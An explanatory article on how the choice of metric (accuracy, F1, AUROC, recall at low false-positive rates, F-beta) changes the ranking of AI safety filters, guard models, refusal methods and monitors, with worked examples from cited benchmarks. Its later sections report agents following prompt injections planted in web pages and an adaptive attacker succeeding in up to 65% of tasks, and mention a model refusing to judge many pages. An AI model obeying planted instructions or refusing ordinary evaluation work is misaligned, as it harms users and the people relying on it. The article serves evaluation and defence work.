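# How the choice of metric decides which safety intervention looks best

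## How safety filters, refusals and monitors are scored

Safety interventions are protections that developers add to keep a language model from helping people do harm or doing harm on its own. Some block dangerous requests, some change the model so that it refuses them, and some monitor the model as it works and raise an alarm. To choose between two interventions, people usually run both on the same test items and compare a single number, or metric, such as accuracy. Metrics differ in how much weight they give to missed harm and false alarms, so an intervention that wins on one metric can lose on another.

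Suppose filter A catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while filter B catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a test on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, A gets 95% of its decisions right and scores 0.95 on F1, a common summary metric. B gets 85% right and scores 0.82. A scores higher on both measures, but it blocks 50 harmless requests, compared with 1 for B. Which filter a company should run depends on how rare harmful requests are in its traffic and how many false alarms it would accept to stop one more harmful request.

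*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed 2024 conference papers and found that accuracy was the most common metric at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

### What each kind of intervention produces

A classifier is a separate model that reads a prompt, a reply or both and sorts it as harmful or benign. It gives a label, a score, or both. Many classifiers are guard models, language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Others are probes, small classifiers that read activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), built at the AI company Anthropic, multiply the activations by learned weights, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability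 that the exchange is harmful.

A refusal method changes how the model itself answers, so scoring it means judging the replies. Most refusal methods train the model, though some steer it instead by adjusting its activations while it runs; the background section of *ALTSTEER* (2026) covers both. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a polite refusal that suggests an alternative. They used another model to mark each reply 0 or 1 for safety and 1 to 4 for helpfulness, then averaged the helpfulness marks over the safe replies only.

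A monitor watches a conversation or an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) and can raise an alert, pause the task or pass the case on. OpenAI's system card (safety document) for GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) describes a monitor in which a fast classifier picks out text about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the reply. The categories overlap because monitors often consist of classifiers, and companies use several kinds of safeguard together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model and offline detection as layers of one system, and warns that the company's monitors will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

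### Four counts and the metrics that come from them

Once an intervention has made a yes-or-no decision about each test item, every item falls into one of four groups. "Positive" here means harmful.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): harmful, flagged | 950 | 700 |
| False negatives (FN): harmful, missed | 50 | 300 |
| False positives (FP): benign, flagged | 50 | 1 |
| True negatives (TN): benign, let through | 950 | 999 |

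The basic metrics are ratios of these counts. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), for instance, uses the formulas below for accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

| Metric | Meaning | Formula | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, or true-positive rate | Share of harmful items that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | Share of benign items that the filter flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 5% | 0.1% |
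| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 95% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all items | 95% | 85% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.95 | 0.82 |

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, explains that low recall means unsafe content reaches users, and a high false-positive rate means the filter blocks a lot of safe content. It treats F1 as a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments, which seems too generous. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it sits closer to the smaller of precision and recall. Filter B's 70% recall therefore lowers its F1 to 0.82, although its precision is almost perfect. If B made 50 false alarms on this test instead of 1, its F1 would only fall to 0.80.

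Recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false-positive rate only from benign ones, so neither depends on how many of each the test contains. Precision, accuracy and F1 change with the prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful, which is 50% here and far lower in most real traffic.

The four groups also apply to refusal methods, provided a judge has sorted the replies. Refusing a harmful request is a true positive, and refusing a harmless one is a false positive, usually called over-refusal.

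### Scores, thresholds and curves

Many classifiers give each item a score that is higher the more harmful the item looks, and the filter flags every item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the recall and false-positive rate it gives. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term to mean these two rates at a fixed threshold.

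Guard models give their verdicts in words, so getting a numeric score takes an extra step. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwanese users, starts from the probability that the model gave to the first word of its verdict. The score is that probability if the word is "unsafe" and one minus that probability if the word is "safe", so a verdict of "safe" at 90% gives a score of 0.1.

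Where to set the threshold depends a good deal on what happens when an exchange is flagged. For the classifiers that make the final decision, Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an older version. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so these flag rates are rough upper limits on the false-positive rates, and Filter B's 0.1% is realistic for a deployed product. Filter A's 5% is a hundred times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached in production. In one of their designs, a first classifier that used little compute flagged about 10% of traffic. That rate would be far too high for a filter that blocks people, but these flags only sent the exchange to a better classifier.

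Nothing in the figures for A and B rules out that they are the same classifier at a loose and a strict threshold. To compare classifiers apart from their thresholds, researchers look at all thresholds at once. Imagine ten requests in a row, sorted by score from highest to lowest, five harmful (H) and five benign (b):

H H H b H b H b b b

A threshold is a cut in this row, and the filter flags everything to the left of it. A cut after the third request gives 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0%. After the fifth, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 20%. After the seventh, recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is 40%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut.

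AUROC is the area under that curve. *The VOROS* (Ratigan and Cowen, 2024) explains that this area also equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random benign one. The row contains 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign request, and the harmful request scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each harmful item, going from left to right. In the row, those precisions are 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.71, so the AUPRC is 0.90.

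Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a narrower measure. An evaluator sets a limit on false alarms, moves the cut as far to the right as the limit allows, and reads off the recall. For the row, recall is 80% with a limit of 20% and 60% with a limit of zero. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call this way of choosing a classifier the Neyman-Pearson criterion. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of filters against adversarial instructions, reports recall at limits of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside both areas. It explains that benign prompts dominate real traffic and that even a modest false-positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. Both it and *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warn that whole-curve averages can hide what happens at very low false-positive rates.

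Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guard models in *POLY-GUARD* but left out AUPRC, partly because it requires scores and commercial filters such as Azure Content Safety don't return them. They also doubted that guard models' word probabilities are calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the items with a score of 0.8 are harmful. The missing scores are a good reason to leave out AUPRC, but the doubt about calibration is a weaker one because AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores.

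### When the order can change

A rank flip occurs when changing only the metric changes which of two interventions scores better. Filter A has higher accuracy but Filter B has higher precision, so their ranking flips between those two metrics.

Some apparent flips in ranking are too small to mean anything. Chu and colleagues trained one version of TWGuard on data with a natural share of harmful prompts, about 7%, and another on an even mix. The evenly trained version had higher recall (96.2% against 94.0%) but lower F1 (0.962 against 0.965). On a test of 665 items, 133 of them harmful, it caught three more harmful items and wrongly flagged about four more benign ones. Even if the two versions disagreed on only those three harmful items, two equally good versions would produce a split that one-sided one time in four, so the test doesn't show that either version is better at catching harm.

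Samples this small are common. The false-alarm test in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of monitors for agents, uses 50 items that call for an alert and 50 that don't, so a single item moves a rate by two percentage points. A huge number of attempts can also hide a small number of events. Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems, both with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. People trying to break them found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, which is less than half the rate. With only 15 weaknesses in all, though, equally strong systems would leave the newer one with two or fewer about a quarter of the time. (That sum treats queries as independent, which they surely weren't.)

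The gap between Filter A and Filter B is much larger, at 250 harmful and 49 benign items. In a real test, though, B's one false alarm in 1,000 benign items would be weak evidence of its true false-alarm rate, which could be as high as about 0.6%, six times the measured rate. Even that is far below A's 5%.

There is also a case in which no flip can happen. If one intervention has both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate on the same data, no sensible metric computed from those two rates puts it behind. Ratigan and Cowen's term for this is that one point dominates the other. "Sensible" means that the metric never gets worse when recall rises and never gets better when the false-positive rate rises, a condition that Provost and Fawcett use in their proofs. The argument takes two steps. Start from the weaker intervention and raise its recall to match the stronger one: the metric can't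 get worse. Then lower its false-positive rate to match: again the metric can't get worse. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the usual metrics are:

- accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·(1 − f)
- precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)
- F1 = 2·p·r / (p·r + p + (1 − p)·f)

All three rise with r and fall with f at any prevalence, as long as the test has items of both kinds. A weighted sum of misses and false alarms also improves in both steps.

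Some interventions improve on one metric without getting worse on another. Chu and colleagues made TWGuard by further training Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model from Meta, which raised recall from 56.4% to 94.0% and cut the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 0.2%. Precision and F1 improved as well. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the results show that TWGuard is better only on Taiwanese prompts of that kind. For a refusal method, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "Pareto improvement" over earlier models, which means better on at least one of two measures, safe handling of harmful requests and helpfulness on legitimate ones, and worse on neither.

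The rule applies only to metrics that depend solely on the two rates. AUROC also depends on performance at every other threshold, so a filter can be better on both rates at its operating point and still have a smaller area under the curve. The rule also doesn't account for running costs, and the newer system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison cost about 50% more to run.

A filter can have both higher recall and higher precision than another and still not satisfy the rule, which is easy to miss in papers that report only those two metrics. If filter A flags 400 of 1,000 harmful items and 10 of 1,000 benign ones, and filter B flags 900 and 20, then B has higher recall (90% against 40%) and slightly higher precision (97.8% against 97.6%), but twice as many false alarms. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024), in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking*, noticed that people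 judging by eye from ROC plots reach different verdicts from people using precision-recall plots.

So the ranking can flip only when one intervention has higher recall and the other has fewer false alarms, as with Filter A and Filter B. Piérard and colleagues write that few people who use ROC plots would dare to name a winner in that situation, because the answer depends on what the application needs. A companion paper, *The Tile* (Piérard, Halin and colleagues, 2024), places accuracy, recall, precision and F1 on a single square map. One axis sets the weight of a caught harmful item relative to a benign item correctly let through, and the other sets the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm.

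## Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on the same decisions

Published comparisons of guard models often contain pairs like Filter A and Filter B. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 items, 43,393 unsafe and 35,938 safe. All the figures below come from the same yes-or-no verdicts, yet one model has the highest recall, another the highest F1 and accuracy, a third the highest precision and a fourth the lowest false-positive rate.

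| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 70.4% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.761 | 73.4% | 31% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 0.586 | 64.8% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (OpenAI) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.380 | 55.6% | 7% |

The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but they follow from the other numbers. Qwen Guard caught 83.97% of the 43,393 unsafe items, or about 36,400. Its precision of 68.79% means that these made up 68.79% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 53,000 items, of which about 16,500 were safe. That is 46% of the safe items. (The paper's plotted confusion matrices imply different rates for most models, such as 39% for Nemotron Safety, but they don't fit the accuracies in its own results table.)

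Compared with Nemotron Safety, Qwen Guard caught about 2,900 more unsafe items and flagged about 5,300 more safe ones. These differences nearly cancel out in F1, but Qwen Guard drops to fifth place on accuracy. ShieldGemma made more false alarms than GPT-OSS Safeguard (about 4,300 against 2,600), but it caught almost twice as many unsafe items, so a larger share of its flags were correct.

The best guard also depends on the metric in most of the benchmark by Kang and colleagues. In nine of its 12 parts, which cover areas such as finance, law and social media, the guard with the best F1 is not the one with the best recall.

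### The case for ranking by recall

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider missed harm a greater risk than a false alarm. This is a strong argument against the models at the bottom of their list. GPT-OSS Safeguard let through three quarters of the unsafe items, and a low false-alarm rate can't make up for that if no other check follows the filter. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a filter that flags everything would rank first.

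The 46% probably overstates how often Qwen Guard would block ordinary users. All the safe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, and no person labelled them. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each text, and Harsh and colleagues counted it as safe if its highest score was 0.5 or less. By their counts, about four in five of the "safe" items scored above 0.3 and more than half scored above 0.4, so most of them are borderline. The score also averages the toxicity of a prompt and the text that followed it. Since the paper tests guards only on prompts, it may have counted a guard as wrong for missing harm that appeared only in the text that followed.

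Moving the cut-off changes which model has the highest F1. Qwen Guard leads at 0.3 and 0.4, Nemotron Safety at 0.5, DynaGuard at 0.6 (by 0.002) and Granite Guardian at 0.7. Harsh and colleagues call the rankings stable across these cut-offs, which is true of first place on recall but not of first place on F1. They also justify using 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but for their top five models it peaks at 0.4.

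### A filter that flags everything

A filter that flagged every item in this benchmark would have 100% recall, and 54.7% of its flags would be right. Its F1 would be

2 × 0.547 × 1 / (0.547 + 1) = 0.707

which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 models, including ShieldGemma. On accuracy, the same filter would beat only two of them.

With prevalence p, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), so the baseline is high on any test with a large share of harmful items. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises its expected F1, whatever the prevalence. A filter that flags a random share q of all items catches a share q of the harmful ones, and its precision stays at p, so its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q), which rises with q. Flagging by coin toss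 would score 0.52 on this benchmark and beat three of the models. One of the three is GPT-OSS Safeguard, which separates unsafe items from safe ones far better than a coin toss, since it flagged unsafe items about 3.5 times as often.

The result is worse on RealToxicityPrompts, the only one of the benchmark's four sources with both safe and unsafe items. There, the flag-everything filter beats nine of the 14 models. With the label cut-off at 0.3, 90.6% of all items count as unsafe, and the filter would get an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for the best model.

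Kang and colleagues generated their safe and unsafe examples in pairs. If each part of their benchmark is evenly split, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.67. On the code-generation part, the best of their 19 guards scored below that, at 0.64. An F1 score is hard to interpret unless the flag-everything score for the same test is reported with it.

### When a model has a third answer

Qwen Guard's first place on recall depends on how Harsh and colleagues treated one of its labels. The model can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Alibaba's Qwen team introduced it in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which reserves "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Harsh and colleagues used strict mode but also give results for loose mode.

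| Qwen Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 46% |
| Loose | 46.8% | 89.1% | 0.613 | 7% |

In loose mode, the model drops from first to tenth on recall and rises from eleventh to first on precision. It also has higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than ShieldGemma, which would then lose its only first place. Harsh and colleagues defend strict mode because they argue that a production system must either block or allow content, and that catching 37 percentage points more of the unsafe content outweighs the extra false alarms.

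In the table, about 30,200 items received the middle label, "controversial", and 53% of them were unsafe, compared with 89% of the items the model called unsafe and 26% of those it called safe. A controversial item was about as likely to be unsafe as an item drawn at random from the benchmark, yet flagging all of them raised F1 by 14 points. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged items and unsafe items, so flagging an extra batch raises it whenever the unsafe share of the batch is more than half the current F1. The current F1 was 0.613, which put the threshold at about 31%, well below the 53% of controversial items that were unsafe.

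The Qwen team's own report scores the model more favorably. For each benchmark, it takes the F1 of whichever mode did better, then averages these scores. On English prompts, the largest version averages 90.0 out of 100, ahead of 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (unrelated to Kang and colleagues' POLY-GUARD). With one mode fixed throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both below the rival's score.

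The report discloses this method and explains that some benchmarks follow stricter policies than others, so a customer could pick the mode that fits. But a customer would have to pick before seeing the labels, and the rival guards had only one mode each. On English replies, the largest version ranks first in either mode.

Strict mode does not always score better on a whole test, either. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a multilingual comparison in which its 4-billion-parameter version, the size that Harsh and colleagues tested, averages 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode. It is just ahead of ShieldGemma-9B in loose mode but falls behind both ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard-7B in strict mode.

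### Giving recall more weight: F-beta

People who think that missed harm matters more than false alarms can keep the structure of F1 and change the weights. With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The Fβ score equals precision when β is 0 and F1 when β is 1, and it approaches recall as β grows. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports the score for β values of 0.5, 1 and 2. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of tools that scan code for security flaws, ranks them by F3 because it treats a missed flaw as far more dangerous than a false alarm. In its example, one scanner has 90% recall and 30% precision, and another has 40% recall and 90% precision. The first scores higher than the second on F3 (0.75 to 0.42) but lower on F1 (0.45 to 0.55).

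Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, worked out how a ranking changes as β rises from zero. It starts as the ranking by precision and turns into the ranking by recall through a series of swaps between neighbours. Two classifiers that precision and recall put in the same order never swap, and two that they put in opposite orders swap exactly once. For two filters X and Y tested on the same N harmful items, where X has the higher recall and Y the higher precision, their formula for the crossing point simplifies to

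β² = (TP of Y × FP of X − TP of X × FP of Y) / (N × (TP of X − TP of Y))

For Filter A and Filter B, β² is (700 × 50 − 950 × 1) / (1,000 × 250), or 0.136, so β is 0.37. Filter B scores higher when β is below that value, and Filter A scores higher when β is above it.

By the same formula, the F1 leader in the 14-model benchmark loses its lead when β rises slightly above 1. Nemotron Safety leads for β between about 0.45 and 1.07, and Qwen Guard overtakes it above that range. Above 1.40, a filter that flags everything beats Qwen Guard. On F3, that filter would score 0.92 and Qwen Guard 0.82. It is therefore a bad idea to choose a large β because missed harm is serious on a test with this many unsafe items, since the useless filter wins.

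The same β can also rank filters differently on tests with different proportions of harmful items. Piérard and colleagues show that the ranking depends on β² multiplied by the ratio of harmful to benign items. If only 1% of items were harmful, Filter A would outscore Filter B only if β were above 3.7, so B would have the higher F1.

They propose choosing the β whose ranking is halfway between the precision ranking and the recall ranking, measured in swaps. On a medical-imaging leaderboard with 16 entries, that β was 0.43, and the F1 ranking was well away from the midpoint. The method finds a fair compromise between the two rankings, but the result depends on which other classifiers are in the comparison. It doesn't determine how many false alarms a company should accept for each extra catch.

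### The count that F1 leaves out

F1 can also be written directly in terms of the four counts:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The formulas for precision, recall and F1 don't include true negatives, the benign items that a filter correctly lets through. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that the number of true negatives could grow from zero to almost the whole test without changing any of the three scores.

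Ignoring true negatives, as F1 does, is sensible in some fields. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) gives the example of a search engine, where true negatives are the irrelevant documents it didn't return, and nobody cares how many there were. A safety filter is different because each true negative is a harmless request that went through, which is all most users want from it. F1 is still a standard choice. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for agents, uses F1 as the reported score for each benchmark and states that it ignores true negatives.

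Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, provide a clear example of what this can do to a ranking. They study prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a web page to redirect an AI agent reading it. Each attacked page in their test has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection. They asked 16 models to say whether a page contained one. With pages supplied as HTML, two of Anthropic's models compare as follows:

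| | F1 | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 86.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 88.0% | 4.0% |

These figures imply that Sonnet 5 caught about 99% of the attacked pages and Opus 5.5 about 80%. Per 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean pages, Sonnet 5 would miss 11 and wrongly flag 253, for 264 errors. Opus 5.5 would miss about 200 and wrongly flag 40, for roughly 240. Opus 5.5 makes fewer errors but has the lower F1, because F1 does not count the 960 clean pages it correctly let through. Accuracy and F1 also rank the models differently when the models read the page as an accessibility tree (the outline of a page that screen readers use), but not when they read it as Markdown, where Sonnet 5 scores higher on both.

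A stricter threshold can lower a detector's F1 ranking even when most people would prefer the result. Chen and colleagues trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which had an F1 of 0.933 and a false-positive rate of 7.4% on Markdown pages. At a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged only 0.88% of clean pages, but its F1 fell to 0.906. That put it below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had an F1 of 0.913 but wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean pages. The detector would still rank above GPT-6 Astra on accuracy, by about half a percentage point.

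Chen and colleagues write that, among the models they prompted, higher F1 generally comes with more false positives. This holds for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 but not for the table as a whole. Most of the weaker models have lower F1 and more false positives than the leaders, as expected of models that are worse at the task. The trade-off matters mainly between strong models with different implicit thresholds.

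Two models can have similar F1 scores but very different numbers of false alarms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their company's guard model scores at most one point below the best open guard on F1 but raises less than half as many false alarms. A very high F1 doesn't rule out a false-alarm problem either. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes an injection detector with an F1 above 0.98 whose flags would mostly be wrong at the attack rates found in real traffic.

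Refusals cause the same problem as the third label. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge a quarter to a third of the pages, and it refused attacked pages more often than clean ones. Its F1 on the HTML pages it judged is 0.904, the second best among the prompted models. If every refusal counts as a flag, its F1 falls to 0.866 and it ranks seventh. A company that treats a refusal as a block should use the lower figure.

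### Detecting an injection and resisting it

All these metrics score a model's verdict on a page. Chen and colleagues also ran 15 of the models as agents, giving each a legitimate task on the attacked page, and had another model judge whether the agent followed the injection. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where an agent followed it, the same model had flagged that page in the separate detection test. The published accuracies and false-positive rates imply that the models flagged roughly 78% of all attacked pages on average. So the models had flagged the pages where they followed the injection almost as often as attacked pages in general.

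The judge counted an agent as having "followed" an injection if it made any movement towards the injected instruction, including an attempted tool call that had no real effect. The agents' prompt also told them not to pause for confirmation. In a separate experiment with 1,024 tasks and a stricter definition of success, the original injections achieved the attacker's goal in only 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. The broader definition is still good enough to compare agents.

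Sonnet 5 had a slightly higher detection F1 than GPT-5.5 on Markdown pages (0.895 against 0.890), but it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. In the stricter experiment, which agent was safer depended on whether attackers could adapt. With the original injections, attackers reached their goal in 2.1% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 0.5% against GPT-5.5. When an automated attacker could revise each injection over as many as 64 attempts, it succeeded in 30.7% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 65.2% against GPT-5.5.

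## Whole-curve scores against recall at a low false-positive rate

AUROC summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds, but a company has to run its filter at a single threshold, usually one that allows few false positives. The filter with the higher AUROC may catch less at that threshold.

### How two curves cross

Suppose two filters sort the same five harmful (H) and five benign (b) requests by score, from highest to lowest:

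Filter C: b H H H H H b b b b

Filter D: H H H b b b H H b b

Filter C scores the harmful request higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and Filter D in 19, so C has the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.76). If the company accepts no false alarms, D catches 60% of the harmful requests and C catches none, because C's top-scoring request is benign. If it accepts one, C catches all of them and D still catches 60%. On an ROC plot, C's curve starts below D's and then crosses it.

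The same can happen on a larger test, with 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose C scores 20 benign requests above every harmful one and sorts everything else perfectly. D scores 800 harmful requests above every benign one and scatters the other 200 at random among the benign ones. C's AUROC is 0.98 and D's is 0.90. A 1% limit allows 10 false alarms, so each filter flags only the requests that score above its eleventh-highest benign request. C's recall is zero because that benign request scores higher than every harmful one, while D's recall is 80%.

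The 989 benign requests below that point don't affect recall at 1%, but they account for almost all of the AUROC. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of the ROC plot, so they add at most 0.01 to the area. A filter with an AUROC of 0.99 could in principle catch nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. Differences are less extreme in practice but still large. The supervised probes in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) all had AUROCs above 0.96, yet their recall at 1% differed by up to 34 percentage points between language models.

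Privacy researchers ran into this problem earlier. *Reasoning's Razor* describes a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues on membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They found that an attack could score well on average accuracy and still identify nobody at realistic thresholds, and they recommended reporting recall at false-positive rates below 0.1%.

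### Reasoning on and off

*Reasoning's Razor*, published by Apple researchers in October 2025, provides the most extensive evidence on safety filters. It compares models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. The models labeled prompts and replies as safe or unsafe on nine test sets. On six others, they checked for hallucinations, defined here as answers that the supplied documents don't support.

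The researchers tested five ordinary chat models and three models that reason by default on both tasks, without extra training. They also tested three models that were each fine-tuned for one of the tasks. To switch off reasoning in the models that reason by default, they inserted an empty reasoning block. The score was always the probability the model gave to the "unsafe" or "fail" label. The table shows three of the models, with averages weighted by test set size.

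| With / without reasoning | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | Lynx-8B (fine-tuned), hallucination | QwQ-32B, hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% / 76.9% | 83.0% / 71.9% | 85.8% / 81.4% |
| AUROC | 0.855 / 0.884 | 0.876 / 0.843 | 0.921 / 0.889 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% / 40.0% | 35.4% / 46.5% | 39.2% / 51.8% |
| Recall at 3% | 32.2% / 54.8% | 53.0% / 53.8% | 62.0% / 61.6% |
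| Recall at 5% | 46.0% / 62.6% | 60.5% / 59.0% | 69.1% / 65.6% |

The fine-tuned safety model is more accurate with reasoning, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is only about a third of what it is without reasoning. AUROC is also higher without reasoning, so it favors the same version as recall does. The accuracy lead depends on the default threshold of 0.5, and a better threshold might have erased it. On OpenAI's moderation test set, for example, verdicts without reasoning have the higher AUROC (0.950 against 0.921) but are 15 points less accurate.

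With reasoning, Lynx-8B and QwQ-32B both have higher accuracy and AUROC but lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Each model's ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, and reasoning starts to give higher recall at a false-positive rate between 1% and 3% for QwQ-32B and between 3% and 5% for Lynx-8B.

Direct verdicts have higher average recall at a 1% false-positive rate than reasoning in all 19 combinations of model and task. Reasoning has higher accuracy in 16 of them and higher AUROC in nine, so a buyer who wanted recall at that rate would have chosen wrongly 16 times by using accuracy and nine times by using AUROC. The 19 results are not independent, because the same test sets recur, and some of the gaps are small. For K2-Think, another model that reasons by default, recall on hallucinations is 53.3% with reasoning and 54.4% without.

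### Why the mistakes are hard to remove

The Apple researchers attribute the loss to the fine-tuned safety model's scores. With reasoning, the model scored most items below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it got wrong. Without reasoning, it scored more items between 0.3 and 0.7, and its scores on the items it got wrong were less extreme.

At the default threshold, the model with reasoning flagged 76.9% of harmful items and 15.3% of benign ones. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% requires a threshold strict enough to remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If the scores of flagged items didn't help distinguish correct flags from false alarms, recall would fall in the same proportion, to about 5%. Measured recall was 13.8%, so the scores do help, but only a little.

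To see how the certainty builds up, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and measured the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rises in both tasks. Part of this rise comes from selection, because an item counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 50%, but that doesn't explain why the average ends close to 100%.

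Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found the same two-peaked scores in models that check content on Meta's products. They suggest this happens because the reasoning often already contains the conclusion, so the label only repeats it. The label's probability then measures how clearly the model stated its conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be right.

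The effect also appears in guards that read images. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested a reasoning guard that gave 99.8% of items a score of zero or one. When limited to flagging at most 1% of benign items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, spreads its scores more evenly, but the two guards have different base models and training objectives, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

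Classifiers that don't reason can also produce extreme scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, have less reliable confidence estimates, and that Qwen3Guard makes many of its errors at over 90% confidence. Reasoning models also differ from one another. On a benchmark of scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reduced the polarisation, while gpt-oss and Magistral reproduced it. The paper suggests that the training method matters more than reasoning itself, but it does not include a controlled test of this.

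### CovidQA and the averaging repair

Reasoning improves recall at a 1% false-positive rate on CovidQA, a set of COVID-19 questions and one of the six hallucination tests. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the supported answers at the default threshold, so the threshold needed little tightening to reach 1%. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, it wrongly flagged 31.2% by default, and its recall at 1% was only 6.4%. Near-certain mistakes reduce recall most when a filter makes far more of them than the limit allows.

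CovidQA is an exception for only some models. The other two models that reason by default and the two largest chat models also did better with reasoning, but the remaining five, including both versions of Lynx, did better without it.

The Apple researchers' main fix is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores, which raised QwQ-32B's recall on CovidQA to 79.2%. If the score with reasoning is almost 0 or 1, the average is about half the direct score in the first case and about 0.5 higher in the second. Reasoning therefore sorts the items into a low group and a high group, and the direct score ranks the items within each group, which is necessary for setting a strict threshold.

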